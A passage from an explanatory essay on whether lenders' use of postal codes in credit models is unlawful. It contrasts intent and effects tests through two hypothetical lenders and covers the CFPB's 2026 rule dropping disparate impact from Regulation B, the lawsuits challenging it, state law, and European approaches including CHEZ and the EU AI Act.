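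Under a test of intent, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, Birch breaks the law and Alder does not. Nobody could tell them apart by inspecting their models, so the case against Birch would have to rest on other evidence of its intent, such as emails, testimony or a decision to reject an equally accurate model that did not use postal codes.

Under a test of effects, or disparate impact, the lender's motives do not matter. The test that federal regulators used for credit until July 2026 had three steps. First, the plaintiff had to show that a practice harmed a protected group disproportionately. The lender could then show that the practice met a legitimate business need. The plaintiff could still win by showing that a less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

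Suppose both lenders would approve 80 per cent of applicants of each race in each area without the code, and because of it they refuse a quarter of the people in A whom they would otherwise have approved. The approval rate falls to 64 per cent for Black applicants and 75.4 per cent for white applicants. This difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the Black approval rate is still 85 per cent of the white rate, and American employment regulators usually look for a ratio below 80 per cent. A court would have to decide which measure to use.

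Alder could probably meet the second step, because default rates in A and B differ. They differ in both the job-loss town and the savings-gap town, though in the savings-gap town the code predicts default only by standing in for race. A court might refuse to count accuracy that comes only from race as a legitimate need, but the three steps do not settle that question.

The outcome may therefore depend on what alternatives the lender has. Replacing the postal code with home value and bank branch narrowed the racial gap but made the model slightly less accurate, so someone has to decide whether the new model serves the lender "as well". Asking applicants about their jobs improved accuracy in the job-loss town but left the average gap between Black and white applicants unchanged, so a court that looked only at that gap might not count asking about jobs as a less harmful alternative.

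Alder's position is harder to judge if it refits the model within one racial group, learns that the code works by standing in for race, and keeps it anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, Alder could keep the code for its accuracy. A plaintiff would answer that a lender that knows the accuracy comes from race is choosing to use race. An intent test therefore gives lenders a reason not to run this check.

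### What the 2026 rule changed

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate-impact liability, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change without amendment on 22 April 2026, and the new text took effect on 21 July.

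CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the published rule, altered three passages that bear on postal codes:

| Passage | Before 21 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| General rule on using information | Congress intended an effects test for judgments of creditworthiness | The Act does not provide for an effects test |
| Official comment on that rule | A neutral practice may be unlawful because of its effects | A neutral practice is unlawful only if the lender uses it as an intentional proxy |
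| Official comment on scoring systems | Neutral factors in a score could face a challenge under the effects test | The CFPB deleted this sentence |

The exception for proxies covers neutral criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of a protected characteristic. Birch is still liable under it, but Alder is not, even if its postal code variable gets all of its predictive power from race. The exception is much narrower than Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, which does not require intent.

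The exception also applies whether a lender uses a neutral criterion to advantage or disadvantage people by race. It would cover a lender that gave extra points to people in mostly Black postal codes to help Black applicants.

The rule does not explain how to prove that a proxy was intentional. Lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone do not prove intent, and it replied that courts are better placed to judge the evidence. One industry commenter accepted that some evidence from an effects case could help to prove intent. A plaintiff might use Birch's approval rates as evidence of intent, but would need other evidence to distinguish Birch from Alder.

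Some car dealers fall outside the CFPB's rule, because the Federal Reserve still writes the regulations that apply to them.

### The dispute over what the Act means

The CFPB bases its reading on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset, and if that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and has no similar phrase.

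Critics read the words "on the basis of" as a reference to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, points out that the Supreme Court used a similar phrase in *Griggs* to describe practices that were unlawful because of their effects. This argument is weak on its own. The CFPB notes that the employment law in *Griggs* used "because of", and that the Court moved between the two phrases without apparent distinction.

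A better argument relies on the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. That section forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" because of race and also has no phrase about consequences, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act uses nearly the same words, so it is hard to see why it would not cover the effects of credit card decisions.

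The CFPB answers that the mortgage section, unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has signs that it covers unintentional discrimination. The section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, since an appraiser who considers the local schools is not acting because of race. The exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protect conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as considering age in a statistically sound score. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one exemption, which Congress added years after it wrote the rest of the section.

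The two sides also disagree about a clause that tells courts to consider, when setting punitive damages, how far a lender's violation was intentional. Critics think this suggests that some violations are unintentional, while the CFPB says the clause could refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to a deliberate plan.

The historical evidence favours the critics. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, and that eight federal bodies jointly recognised the effects test in 1994. The CFPB accepts that the committee reports support an effects test but argues that they cannot supply words missing from the statute. Some of its supporters also pointed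 out that Congress wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974, two years before the reports.

According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have held that the Act covers discriminatory effects, though without analysing its text, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The CFPB also argues that an effects test can defeat the purpose of the Act. A lender worried about its approval rates might start considering race when it sets policies, or might drop a policy that would have expanded lending overall. Opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders doing this. They also argued that lending differs from university admissions because a loan to one applicant does not keep another from getting one.

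The complaint's argument about automated models applies to Alder. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that, without an effects test, a modeller's choice of data can "bake in" earlier discrimination without anyone being liable. The CFPB responds that intentional proxies are still unlawful and that the effects test might discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit. It accepts that neutral policies with unequal effects will no longer create liability and attributes this to Congress.

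### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination and say they have lost work because lenders now need less testing. The plaintiffs dispute the meaning of the Act, and they also argue that the CFPB did not properly weigh costs and benefits and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. They could therefore win without a ruling on the effects test.

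The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case is pending. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the two sides will not finish submitting written arguments until 12 January 2027. In the blog's view, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, instead describes the courts' likely response as unclear.

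The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither case appears to have led to a ruling on the rule by early December 2026.

Despite the rule, a rejected applicant can still argue in court that the Act itself covers effects. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. But the applicant would have to persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. The Act also protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. Alder could use that defence for loans it refuses while the rule is in force.

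### Home loans

If Alder also uses its model for mortgages, it must comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the effects test still applies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group whose lawyers are working on the Massachusetts case, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act also covers home equity loans and loans for repairs. The same postal-code feature may therefore expose Alder to a claim when it refuses a mortgage but not, under the federal regulation, when it refuses a credit card.

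*Inclusive Communities* also made these claims harder to win. A plaintiff cannot rely on a racial disparity alone but must identify a policy that causes it. Much the same objection defeated Cherry's scattergram. The requirement may be easier to meet when the lender uses a computer model, because an expert can rescore the same applications with a neutral postal code if the plaintiff can get access to the model.

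The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also has a disparate-impact rule, which dates to 2013 (HUD, 2026). The rule includes a test that sets out which side has the burden of proof at each step. HUD successfully defended the rule in federal court in 2023, and the challenger appealed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that HUD told the appeals court in December 2025 that it intended to reconsider the rule. HUD proposed to repeal the rule on 14 January 2026.

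As of early December 2026, HUD does not appear to have completed the repeal. If it does, courts will decide these cases without an agency test (Lehman 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*). The effects test would remain part of the Fair Housing Act, because an agency cannot overturn a Supreme Court decision, but it would be less clear what each side has to prove.

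### State law

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a claim that a lender's policy has discriminatory effects now depends mainly on state law. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, but only some cover discriminatory effects. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law, which helps mortgage applicants but not credit card applicants.

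On 17 September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their states' laws still prohibit both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impacts. The other states are California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) confirms that the guidance covers lending. The guidance creates no new obligations, so it is useful to a rejected applicant mainly as a sign that these officials intend to bring cases.

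California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported its passage on 3 September, when the bill still needed the governor's signature.

A national lender could build separate models for states with and without an effects test, but that would be expensive. Some lenders' representatives told the CFPB that they would have to keep checking the effects of their policies because of state law and the Fair Housing Act. The consultancies' loss of business suggests that other lenders have cut back on these checks. Alder has the least reason to check its policies' effects if it makes no home loans and operates only where state law requires proof of intent.

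### Whether a lender may fit a model with race

Pope and Sydnor's method uses race to estimate the weights but not to tell applicants apart. American law does not clearly permit this, and the 2026 rule makes it riskier.

Most lenders outside the mortgage market lack the race data to try it, and the 2026 rule kept the ban on asking for that data. Regulation B also forbids lenders from considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction". A lender might argue that building a model is not part of any transaction, and that the finished model gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race.

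The argument against the method is that race has still changed people's scores. In the savings-gap town, the method raises the predicted default risk for everyone in area B from 6.6 to 7.8 per cent, and 540 of the 600 applicants there are white. If the lender refused a white applicant as a result, that person could claim that the lender had considered race. The lender would reply that the earlier prediction was lower only because the postal code had been acting as a proxy for race, and that the method had removed an advantage based on race instead of creating one.

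The Act lets a lender consider an applicant's age in a score that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", subject to limits that protect older people. It has no equivalent exception for race, which makes it harder to argue that the Act allows using race to fit a model.

The CFPB's reasoning is unfavourable to Pope and Sydnor's method, although the agency did not discuss it. The CFPB objected to lenders considering protected characteristics "in developing policies and procedures", even to avoid discrimination, and warned that adjusting policies to balance racial outcomes could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Fitting a model with race can leave a gap between groups, as it does in the job-loss town, so it is not racial balancing. But a regulator that held the CFPB's view might still object to any use of race in developing a model.

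Using estimated race only to audit a finished model is legally safer than letting it affect applicants' scores. Even so, when several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants, it declined, saying that the guidance they needed would be too detailed for a regulation. The legal risk of searching for a fairer race-blind model falls between these two uses, because no applicant's race enters the model but the lender chooses among models partly by their racial results.

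### Europe

A European Union directive adopted in 2000 bans direct and indirect racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Under its rule on indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the directive to a company's treatment of a neighbourhood. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put its meters on pylons six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma but ran a shop in the district, complained.

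The court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours, much as Judge Evans had allowed Cherry to sue. If the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, the practice was direct discrimination. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the Bulgarian court had to decide whether it was justified. Birch's practice would be direct discrimination, while Alder's could be indirect. A lender that marks down a district raises the same questions, although the case was not about credit.

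Finnish law can prohibit discrimination based on where people live, even without a link to race. Its Non-Discrimination Act ends its list of protected characteristics with "other personal characteristics", which can include place of residence. In the 2018 case about a bank's score, the tribunal did not have to find that the applicant's address was a proxy for his ethnic origin. It prohibited the bank's practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

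Germany has dealt with addresses through data protection law instead. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, as it took effect in 2018, let a company use address data in a score if it showed by a recognised statistical method that the data mattered to the prediction, used other data as well, and told the person in advance that it planned to use the address. Alder could meet these conditions by sending a notice and keeping the rest of its model. None of the conditions concerns the effect on ethnic minorities. The German government proposed banning address data from scoring in 2024, but the bill lapsed when that parliament's term ended early in 2025.

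The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of the high-risk systems must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Many lenders must also assess the effect on people's rights before they use such a system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. The Act does not ban the use of postal codes, and it is less clear whether a traditional scorecard counts as AI.

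The 2024 text also addresses the problem American lenders face when they want to fit a model with race. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Correcting bias could include Pope and Sydnor's method, though the text mentions no particular technique.

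A lender may be allowed to use data on race but unable to get it. Germany's census does not record race, so a German lender could not look up the racial mix of a postal code as American auditors do. For the same reason, an applicant there would have difficulty proving indirect discrimination.
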